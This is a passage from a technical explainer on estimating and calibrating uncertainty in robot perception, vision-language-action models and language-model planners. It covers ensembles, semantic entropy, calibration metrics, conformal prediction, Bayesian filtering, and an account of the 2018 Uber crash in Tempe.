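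BatchEnsemble is designed to provide an ensemble's benefits with little more computation and memory than a single network. Its members share one large matrix of weights in each layer, and each member rescales the rows and columns of that matrix with its own small vectors. In this test it did little better than a single network. In a further experiment on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and their predictions almost never differed, which may explain the result.

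Zamyatin and colleagues note that earlier, more favourable results for BatchEnsemble came from larger networks and longer training. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) also found that the method matched or outperformed a deep ensemble under distribution shift on some tabular datasets, including Adult. Before relying on any ensemble designed to save computation, engineers should probably measure how often its members disagree.

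### The best estimator depends on its use

Benchmarks often judge epistemic estimates by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs, as in the last column above. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this measure also predicts how well the estimates work for other uses. They compared fourteen methods on several datasets, including 10,000 photographs with about fifty human labels each. That many labels show how ambiguous an image is, so they could calculate a model's regret, the part of its expected error that a perfect model would avoid.

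On those photographs, a method's rank at finding high-regret images was almost unrelated to its rank at recognising unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for mildly unfamiliar images and 0.04 for very unfamiliar ones. The ranking for finding high-regret images had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. An estimator that is good at noticing a strange object on the counter may therefore be poor at predicting which ordinary bowls the robot will misjudge.

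The same study complicates the finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rise and fall almost together. The true quantities were themselves correlated at 0.87 on these photographs, so highly correlated estimates are not necessarily bad. Separating the estimates still helped little in practice. On two datasets where the true risk and the regret clearly differed, the best combination of a method's two estimates typically came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate.

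### Why one foundation model breaks the decomposition

Uncertainty is harder to estimate when the learned component is a foundation model, such as the language model that plans the robot's actions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty estimators for language models, points out that the entropy formula requires a probability distribution over a model's parameters. Large language models have too many parameters to approximate that distribution well, and users often can't access the parameters.

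With a single model, the average prediction is that model's prediction, so the two entropies in the subtraction are equal and the mutual information is zero, regardless of what the model has learned. If we deploy only model A from the second row of the first table, the total falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, all of it aleatoric. The 0.53 bits of disagreement disappear from the calculation even though we have learned nothing more about the bowl.

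If the model is asked the same question ten times, its answers vary because the software picks words partly at random, using probabilities from one fixed set of weights. Their spread shows how the model distributes probability over answers. It doesn't recover the missing epistemic term, which reflects how much equally plausible models would differ.

Sinha and colleagues rule out ensembles at this scale because they require too much computation. Training is the largest burden, since even one training run of a foundation model takes a great deal of computation. Running an ensemble also takes a lot of memory. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so five such models take up 70.

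A compromise is to freeze one large model and train an ensemble of small add-ons for it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This restores a distribution over a small fraction of the weights, but the ensemble members share everything the original model learned, including any mistakes. Kirsch warned in 2025 that sharing weights can make an ensemble behave as if it had far fewer members.

### What to measure in a language model instead

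Engineers therefore use substitutes, which the survey by Liang and colleagues groups by where in the model's computation they take their measurement. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Components in each layer read the hidden states and add updates to them. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token, building its answer one token at a time. An estimator can use the individual updates, the hidden state, the token probabilities or the meanings of finished answers.

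Each stage discards information. Adding the updates hides how much each component contributed. Converting the hidden state into probabilities loses its overall magnitude, and grouping answers by meaning loses their wording. Later measurements cannot recover what an earlier stage removed, but this matters only if the lost information is relevant to the question.

#### Token probabilities

The uncertainty signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to its own words, usually averaged over the answer so that long answers are not penalised for their length. It requires access to these probabilities but no extra passes through the model. However, it mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. For example, a planner might assign a probability of 0.4 to "the plastic one", 0.4 to "the bowl made of plastic" and 0.2 to "the metal one". The entropy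 over these phrases is 1.52 bits. If the phrases are grouped by meaning, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.72 bits, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty is about wording.

A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the confidence estimate. The phrasing of a one-word response can vary little, but the estimate depends on how well the model judges answers.

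#### Confidence stated in words

Engineers can also prompt the model to state its confidence. This works with any model, even one accessed through a company's online service, and requires only a few extra words. However, a stated confidence such as "90% confident" is itself generated text and is often too high. Its calibration varies with the wording of the prompt and gets worse under distribution shift.

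Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken so far. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently outperform the baseline. Fine-tuning can improve calibration, but engineers can't always retrain the model they use.

#### Agreement among samples and entropy over meanings

If the model gives the same answer every time, it is more likely to be right than if its answers vary. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this precise:

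1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a second language model to check each pair of answers, and treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other.
3. Group the equivalent answers.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, either from the probabilities of the answers or from how many fall into each group.

This removes uncertainty about wording, and the version that counts answers needs no access to the model's internals. It requires several complete generations plus the comparisons, which is practical for a planner that can take a few seconds but not for a controller that acts many times a second. With few samples, it also tends to underestimate the true entropy.

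Semantic entropy fails most seriously when the model is consistently wrong. If the model has firmly learned that all ceramic is safe in a microwave, every sampled answer will wrongly call the gold-rimmed bowl safe, and the semantic entropy will be zero. High entropy is easier to act on, but it can come from either a gap in the model's knowledge or ambiguity in the owner's request, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

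#### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model's answer will be correct. Once trained, it needs only a single pass. It can detect signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Some robot failure detectors use activations in a similar way.

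Probes require access to the model's internals and usually a set of answers labelled for correctness. Semantic entropy probes do not need these labels because they learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state, but they also reproduce the failures of semantic entropy. A probe is itself a learned model, so one trained on trivia questions may not work on a robot's plans for kitchen tasks.

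The individual updates inside the model are the hardest signal to use because there are so many, but they are especially useful for tracing where an answer came from. For example, if a label in the camera image reads "not for microwave use", engineers can measure how much the model attended to the label compared with the words it had already generated.

#### How much the internal signals add

Liang and colleagues tested how much each stage adds by training probes to predict whether an answer is correct. They started with measurements of meaning from one main answer and 20 samples, then added the token probabilities, the hidden state and the component updates one at a time. The table gives the AUROC for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two sets of factual questions and one multiple-choice exam.

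| Signals available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The hidden state added more than the other two signals on the factual questions, and it helped most with confident errors, which a planner is least likely to catch. The gains are modest when a system can draw 20 samples, and they were smaller in the two other models tested. All three models were fairly small and answered single questions, so the figures may not hold for the larger models that now plan for robots and agents.

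Of the 159 papers in the survey, 146 evaluate their estimates by whether the answer is correct, and only 3 look at whether the question has a single clear reading. When the owner says "the bowl" and two are on the counter, the robot needs to recognize that the request is ambiguous. A probe trained on trivia has probably learned little about ambiguity.

### Matching estimators to components and budgets

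The choice of method depends on what engineers can change in a component, how often it runs and what data they have. The pairings below are a judgement based on the evidence above. Runtime compute is given as a multiple of that for one ordinary prediction.

| Component and budget | Suitable estimator | Extra cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision network, with computing power to spare | Deep ensemble of three to five | 3–5 times the training and running cost | Members share the same errors |
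| Finished network that already uses dropout | Monte Carlo dropout | About 20 passes | Underestimates doubt about unfamiliar objects |
| Finished network, no retraining possible | Laplace approximation on the last layer | One calculation after training | Treats the earlier layers as certain |
| Fast perception, training images available | Distance in activation space | Constrained training, then one pass | Measures unfamiliarity more than error |
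| Fast perception, examples of unfamiliar objects available | Evidential or prior network | New training, then one pass | Arbitrary scale of evidence |
| Language planner behind an online service, a few seconds per decision | Entropy over meanings | 10–20 answers plus comparisons | Misses consistent errors |
| Language planner choosing among a few short options | Token probabilities | Almost none | Sensitive to wording |
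| Closed language model, one call allowed | Stated confidence | A few words | Often overconfident |
| Open language model, labelled outcomes available | Probe on hidden states | Labelling and training, then one pass | May fail on new kinds of task |
| Open language model that engineers can fine-tune | Several LoRA add-ons | One short training run and one pass per add-on | Members share all earlier training |

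## Checking that stated confidence matches results

Before a robot relies on an uncertainty estimate, engineers have to compare the estimate with actual outcomes. They collect jobs for which they know both the outcome and the confidence the robot reported beforehand, then calculate one or more standard measures.

### Three measures of a confidence score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate, the same measure as in the comparison of estimators on corrupted images. Engineers sort N jobs by confidence, divide them into bins, and calculate

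ECE = Σ (jobs in bin / N) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The result depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, overconfidence on some jobs can cancel underconfidence on others. With too many bins, each holds only a few jobs, and chance differences look like miscalibration.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An estimator minimizes its expected Brier score by reporting the true probability of success, so the score rewards calibration. It also rewards confidence that is higher for jobs that succeed than for jobs that fail. Negative log-likelihood has the same properties but penalizes confident errors more. A failure at 99% confidence has a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a log penalty of 4.6.

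AUROC measures only discrimination. When a success and a failure have the same confidence, the pair counts as half.

Suppose a kitchen robot does ten jobs and succeeds at five. The table compares three ways it might have assigned confidence scores to those jobs, with jobs of equal confidence in the same bin.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every job | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
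| 95% for each success, 85% for each failure | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 80% for five jobs (four succeed), 20% for the other five (one succeeds) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The constant 50% is calibrated but does not show which jobs are more likely to succeed. The second score ranks the jobs perfectly, but a planner that trusts its 85% will go ahead with five jobs that all fail. The third score ranks the jobs less well than the second, but a planner can use its numbers without adjusting them.

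### Correcting a miscalibrated score

Engineers can often correct a score without retraining the model. A classifier calculates a number called a logit for each label and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in 2017, first divides every logit z by the same constant T:

p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Engineers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out examples. A value above 1 makes the model less confident. If a network assigns 95% to plastic and 5% to metal, the odds are 19 to 1. With T = 2, the odds fall to the square root of 19, about 4.4 to 1, and the confidence in plastic falls to 81%. A confidence of 60% would fall to 55%.

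The correction doesn't change which material the robot picks, because the most probable label stays the same. With two labels, it also can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, so it would only partly correct the second score in the table. Platt scaling can move confidences across 50% because it includes a shift. It replaces the confidence c with 1 / (1 + exp(−(αc + β))) and fits α and β to held-out outcomes. For example, with α = 100 and β = −90, 95% becomes 99.3% and 85% becomes 0.7%. Neither method can improve the constant 50%, because it is the same for every prediction.

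Both corrections depend on how well the held-out examples match the conditions of use. A temperature fitted to clear photographs may be far too low once the camera steams up.

### How well calibrated are robots' action models?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) measures whether these models' confidence matches their success rate. It tests OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each of LIBERO's four suites has ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements each, so each model made 500 attempts per suite. Compressed versions of OpenVLA brought the total to 22 combinations of model and suite.

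These models build a movement from tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. OpenVLA chooses seven tokens per movement, one for each dimension of the arm's movement and one for the gripper. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot moved, and treated the average as the model's confidence that the job would succeed. Training does not guarantee that this average matches the chance of success, because it only teaches the model to imitate demonstrated movements. The table shows five of the results.

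| Model | Suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the suites where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend, perhaps because their tokens encode movements in a compressed form that is less closely related to success.

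The models also erred in different directions. NORA failed only 4% of the Object tasks, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its 0.210 ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. OpenVLA's Brier score on LIBERO-10 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50% confidence. A robot builder who switches models therefore can't keep the old confidence threshold.

On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA's confidence does not even rank jobs usefully. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, measured confidence from the token probabilities during each attempt and found an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Godwin then fine-tuned the model on its own successes and failures to make its confidence higher in successful attempts. AUROC rose to 0.73, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A simple probe on the unmodified model's internal state reached 0.64 without changing the model's behaviour.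 With only 100 test arrangements, the AUROC gap between the fine-tuned model and the probe could be due to chance, so the probe may be the safer choice.

Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections that leave the robot's movements unchanged. In one, a language model rephrased each instruction in 20 ways, and they averaged the confidence over the rephrasings while the robot followed the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite and from 0.151 to 0.116 on the Goal suite, but changed the other three models' ECE very little. In the other, they fitted a separate Platt scaling to each dimension of movement, because one dimension's ECE could be twice another's. This reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

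They also found that OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or worsened. A model can report high confidence in its next movement even after it has knocked the bottle over. All of these tests took place in simulation, on tasks like those in the models' fine-tuning data, so calibration in a real kitchen could well be worse.

### VLAConf and the limits of a low calibration error

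Some newer VLAs, such as π0.5, generate continuous movements and have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from the model's internal state instead. It labels every step of the successful demonstrations with 64 random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the flips from the internal state and the step number. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for a state that occurs n times is the average of its n flips, which has an expected square of 1/n. The network's output is therefore close to zero for states that are common in successful demonstrations and large for rare ones. Platt scaling then converts the outputs into a probability of success, using a small set of attempts with known outcomes.

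The table shows average results for π0.5 on three LIBERO suites, halfway through each attempt.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the internal state | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant prediction has by far the lowest ECE, so an engineer who compared these methods on ECE alone would choose it, even though it cannot pick out a single failure.

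The AUROC of 0.876 may overstate performance. Huang and colleagues defined the halfway point of a successful attempt as half the time it took to succeed, which a robot can't know in advance. Failed attempts usually run until time is up, so their halfway point probably comes later, and a method that uses the step number could score higher because of that difference.

VLAConf's predictions from before the robot moved had a Brier score of 0.082 on π0.5. A simple calculation suggests that always reporting each suite's success rate would have scored slightly better, at about 0.079. The useful information therefore seems to come from watching the attempt.

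The method also worked on simulated tasks with changed objects, lighting and camera positions, but only after Huang and colleagues refitted the Platt scaling for each changed suite. So the results do not show that a calibration fitted in one setting works in another.

The physical-arm data cover 151 attempts at three tasks. The last column, again calculated from the success rates, gives the Brier score of a constant prediction chosen with hindsight.

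| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the constant on any of the three. Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal stays informative on real robots, but these figures give little support for that, and the paper reports no AUROC for the physical tasks.

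The strongest evidence that the score is useful comes from simulation. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts. When an expert controller briefly took over in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence, success rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when a similar number of randomly chosen attempts received help. This test also used hindsight, because the researchers chose the 10% after seeing the complete attempts.

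### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to an unreliable score. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the engineer chooses, even if the model is badly calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose engineers want the robot's set of possible materials to omit the right one at most 15% of the time:

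1. They collect 19 photographs of bowls whose materials they know and which the model did not train on.
2. For each photograph they calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct material. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With n = 19 examples and an error allowance α of 0.15, k is 20 × 0.85 = 17.
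4. If the 17th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps every material with a score of at most 0.70, which means a confidence of at least 0.30.

If a new photograph scores 85% plastic, 10% metal and 5% ceramic, the set is {plastic} and the robot can go ahead. If another scores 52% plastic, 41% metal and 7% ceramic, the set is {plastic, metal} and the robot should look again or ask. Ren and colleagues' kitchen planner applies the same idea to candidate plans and asks for help when more than one remains in the set.

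The rule works because the score of the new photograph's correct material is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted, provided the photograph comes from the same source as the other 19. The set contains the correct material when that score is at or below the 17th smallest calibration score. Without ties, this happens exactly when the score takes one of the first 17 places, which has a probability of 17/20, or 85%. Ties can only raise this probability.

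The argument holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then less useful. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach 85%, but only by including most of the materials every time.

For a quantity such as a distance, engineers can score each prediction by dividing its error by the model's uncertainty estimate. If the chosen score is 1.8 and the model estimates 32 cm with an uncertainty of 2 cm, the interval is 32 ± 3.6 cm.

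Very small error allowances require many calibration examples. When k is larger than n, the robot has to keep every answer, so an allowance of 1% requires at least 99 examples. Rueß's target of less than one hazardous behaviour in a billion operations would require about a billion examples, so this method alone cannot meet it.

### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over new cases like the calibration cases and over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, so it may not hold for every subgroup. If 15% of bowls are enamelled, the prediction sets could always contain the right material for the other bowls and never for the enamelled ones, and still reach 85% overall. Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups in advance and have enough examples of each.

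It also does not apply to each individual bowl. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can achieve this without assumptions about the data.

An average can also hide a higher error rate in the cases where the robot acts alone. Suppose 60% of the sets contain a single material and are right 80% of the time, while the other 40% contain more and are right 92.5% of the time. The average is 85%, but the robot acts without help mainly on the single-material sets, and one in five of those is wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the rate separately for each set size.

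The true rate also depends on which examples are in the calibration set. With 19 examples and a 15% allowance, it follows a Beta(17, 3) distribution, which has an average of 85%. But about one calibration set in twenty would leave the robot with a true rate below 70%, and the engineers would not know. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples, which for a 90% target typically gives a true rate between 88% and 92%.

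### Why a robot breaks the assumption

The symmetry argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. A robot's data rarely meet this condition. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that a robot's data resemble a time series whose distribution can change. For instance, if the robot misjudges a bowl in one camera frame, it will probably misjudge it in the next hundred.

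Calibration is harder when the robot's own actions change the behaviour it is trying to predict. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin around it. Engineers calibrate the margin while the car drives cautiously, and find that a small one is enough. With that smaller margin, the car drives closer or faster and the pedestrian reacts differently, so the calibration data no longer describe the pedestrian's behaviour. Recalibrating changes the margin, which changes the driving and therefore the pedestrian's behaviour again. The same could happen in a kitchen if a robot calibrated at low speed began to move its arm faster near its owner's hands.

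### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

One repair is to keep adjusting the error allowance. In the method of Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the robot checks after each prediction whether its set contained the right answer and updates the allowance:

new allowance = old allowance + γ × (target error rate − error),

where the error is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 15% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.017 and makes the next sets larger, while a correct set raises it by 0.003. The two balance when 15% of the sets miss. Over a long period the error rate approaches the target, however the data change.

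That guarantee concerns only the long-run average. A robot could miss 15 times in a row, then be right 85 times, and still meet its target. The robot also has to learn the right answer after each prediction, which is easy for a pedestrian's next position but not for the material of a bowl. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to robots that get only occasional corrections from a human expert. The robot uses its adjusted intervals to decide when to request more feedback. In one example, the robot learned to wipe a drawing off a surface in a straight line, and the expert later switched to a zigzag.

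### Adding a margin for changed conditions

Robust conformal prediction enlarges the sets in advance by enough to cover any change up to a stated size. If engineers know that new conditions can raise a nonconformity score by at most 0.05, they can raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 and keep every material with a confidence of at least 0.25. It is hard to find a margin that is large enough to be valid but small enough for the robot to do its task.

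Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the margin by first generating calibration data that resemble the new conditions. They assume that the robot can observe some quantity that tracks the change, such as traffic density. In their simulation, a car drives along a two-lane corridor with one vehicle coming towards it and another travelling the same way in the other lane. The observable quantity is the average sideways speed of those two vehicles over a short initial period. The car then proceeds as follows:

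1. A diffusion model, a type of generative model, takes the observed speed and produces synthetic prediction errors typical of such traffic.
2. The car takes the conformal quantile of those errors and adds a margin for the difference between the synthetic errors and real ones.
3. It plans a path that avoids the resulting region around each vehicle's predicted position.

The researchers created ten environments in which the vehicles moved differently than in the original calibration data. They trained the diffusion model on five and held out the other five. They compared four planners at a target of 90%.

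| Source of calibration errors | Added margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | None | Frequent safety violations when the car planned only once |
| Diffusion model | None | Some safety violations when the car planned only once |
| Diffusion model | Estimated from data from the new environment | Near-perfect safety and 90% coverage in all ten environments |
| Diffusion model | Calculated from a bound on the diffusion model's error | Near-perfect safety and 90% coverage in all ten environments |

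Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when the regions were too small, so a test that counts only collisions can miss a calibration failure.

Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step. Generating the 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors needed for a 90% target brought the total to less than half a second. But the simulated car moved in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real car might need faster generation or less frequent planning.

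The guarantee also depends on the size of the margin, and both ways of setting the margin use some data from the new conditions or similar ones. Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work the case where other vehicles react to the car's plans.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address that case by limiting how much the robot's behaviour can change between calibrations. The car starts with a safety radius so large that it is valid for any way of driving. It drives repeatedly with that radius, and engineers calculate the conformal quantile q of the pedestrian's deviations from the predicted path. The next radius has to cover q plus the largest extra deviation that the new way of driving could cause. If that extra is at most κ times the change in the radius, and q is smaller than the current radius, the smallest safe choice is

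new radius = (q + κ × current radius) / (1 + κ).

With a current radius of 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 m. Going straight to 0.8 m would assume that the pedestrian doesn't react to the change.

In a simulation with a 90% target and 1,000 drives per round, this method's predicted region contained the pedestrian at least 90% of the time, while the region's radius shrank and settled at about 0.78. Recalibrating without the extra margin reduced that rate to almost zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, with one drone among five others, no collisions occurred with any method, because the other drones had learned to avoid them.

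*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar bounds for teams of machines. It notes that some alternative repairs guarantee only long-run average coverage, or convergence to a stable behaviour, not coverage after each update.

All these margins depend on a limit to how strongly others react. Engineers can estimate that limit for drones running known software, but it is harder to estimate for people. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a car at one speed may stay on the kerb if the car comes slightly faster, so a small change in driving can produce a large change in the path the car has to predict.

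## Carrying uncertainty through a chain of components and steps

A calibrated estimate describes one prediction at one moment, but a robot combines many predictions before it finishes a job. The camera produces a reading, a tracker combines it with earlier readings, a planner uses the result, and the arm may then carry out fifty steps. Rueß's third activity is to understand how uncertainty accumulates along such chains. Engineers can calculate the accumulated uncertainty where they know how the parts depend on each other, but otherwise they have to learn it from complete attempts at the job.

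### Bayesian filtering

A Bayesian filter maintains a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. It repeats three steps:

1. Predict: work out how the world may have changed since the last update.
2. Observe: take a new reading.
3. Update: multiply the probability of each state by the likelihood, which is the chance of getting that reading if that state were the true one. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

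In symbols, with x for the state now, x′ for the state before and y for the new reading,

predicted belief in x = Σ p(x | x′) × old belief in x′, summed over x′,

new belief in x = p(y | x) × predicted belief in x / total,

where the total is the sum of the numerator over all states.

Suppose a bowl is equally likely to be plastic or metal, and the robot's material reading is right 80% of the time for either. After one reading of "plastic", the probability that the bowl is plastic is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80. A second, independent reading of "plastic" raises it to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94. The arithmetic is simpler in odds, because each "plastic" reading multiplies the odds of plastic by 4, from 1 to 4 to 16.

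The prediction step usually lowers confidence. If there is a 10% chance that somebody swaps the two bowls while the robot is turned away, its belief that the bowl is plastic falls from 0.94 to 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.85.

For continuous quantities such as distance, the filter takes a simple form, called the Kalman filter, if the errors follow bell curves and the motion is linear. It stores only an average and a variance for each quantity. Suppose it predicts that the bowl's rim is 32 cm away, with a variance of 4 cm², and a new reading is 30 cm with a variance of 1 cm². The estimate moves 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the way towards the reading, to 30.4 cm, and the variance falls to 0.8 cm². For less regular problems, a particle filter represents the belief as many specific guesses, which it moves and reweights. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) also covers smoothing,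 which uses later readings to revise estimates of earlier states.

The filter needs likelihoods, but a vision network outputs the probability of each material given the image, and that probability already includes the material's base rate in the training data. If 80% of the training photographs showed plastic bowls, an output of 80% plastic carries no information about this bowl. Engineers have to divide each output by the material's base rate before passing it to the filter.

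### Readings that repeat the same error

In Bayes' theorem, the probability of a new reading depends on the state and on all earlier readings. Gustafsson and Hendeby show in *Bayes Optimal Filter Recursion* where the usual filter drops the earlier readings and keeps only the state. This step is valid if each reading's error is independent of the others.

Suppose glare on a metal bowl makes it look like plastic, and the second image has the same glare. If the second reading always repeats the first, it would be "plastic" whatever the bowl was made of. Its likelihood is therefore the same for both materials, and the belief that the bowl is plastic should stay at 0.80. A filter that assumes the readings are independent would raise it to 0.94. After ten identical frames, which a video camera records in a fraction of a second, the filter would put the odds at about a million to one, when the correct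 odds are still 4 to 1.

A second reading that partly repeats the first adds some evidence, but less than an independent one. If it copies the first with probability 0.5 and is independent otherwise, a second "plastic" has a probability of 0.9 for a plastic bowl and 0.6 for a metal one. The odds that the bowl is plastic rise from 4 to 6, and the belief from 0.80 to 0.86. A robot can get more information from a second image by moving the camera first. Engineers can also add the glare, which affects both readings, to the state so that the filter estimates it along with the material.

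### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A tracker can also throw away evidence it should have kept. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

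The software predicted where an object would go from its tracking history (its previous positions) and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When an object's classification changed, the software ignored its tracking history. It treated objects in the class "other" as static. The pedestrian's classification changed repeatedly as she crossed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more detailed technical account from the same investigation, gives the same timings as those below.

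| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
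| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then, the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

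From about 44 mph, and within the software's braking limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, about the distance it covered in the last 2.2 seconds. By the start of those 2.2 seconds, the software had been detecting the pedestrian for more than three seconds, so a correct prediction at any point in that time could have been early enough for the car to stop.

A Bayesian filter could have kept one belief over position, velocity and class together. New evidence that the object was a bicycle would then have changed the class probabilities without erasing the evidence that it was moving steadily across the road. Besides discarding this history, the software could not assign anyone the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even when the classification briefly stayed at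 "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted movement along the lane.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because a phone had distracted her. It also blamed Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators, among other factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep tracking history across reclassifications, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Because the new software included all these changes and others, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped by itself.

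### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated trajectory

Dependence causes a similar problem when engineers combine confidence across the steps of a task. Lin and colleagues prove that an agent can be calibrated at every step while the product of its step confidences is wrong for the trajectory, the whole sequence of actions and observations in one attempt.

The proof uses a task that succeeds only if both of its steps succeed, and one fair coin decides both outcomes. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 50% confidence at each step is calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each step, but the task never succeeds. No formula that uses only the step confidences can be right in both cases.

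For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

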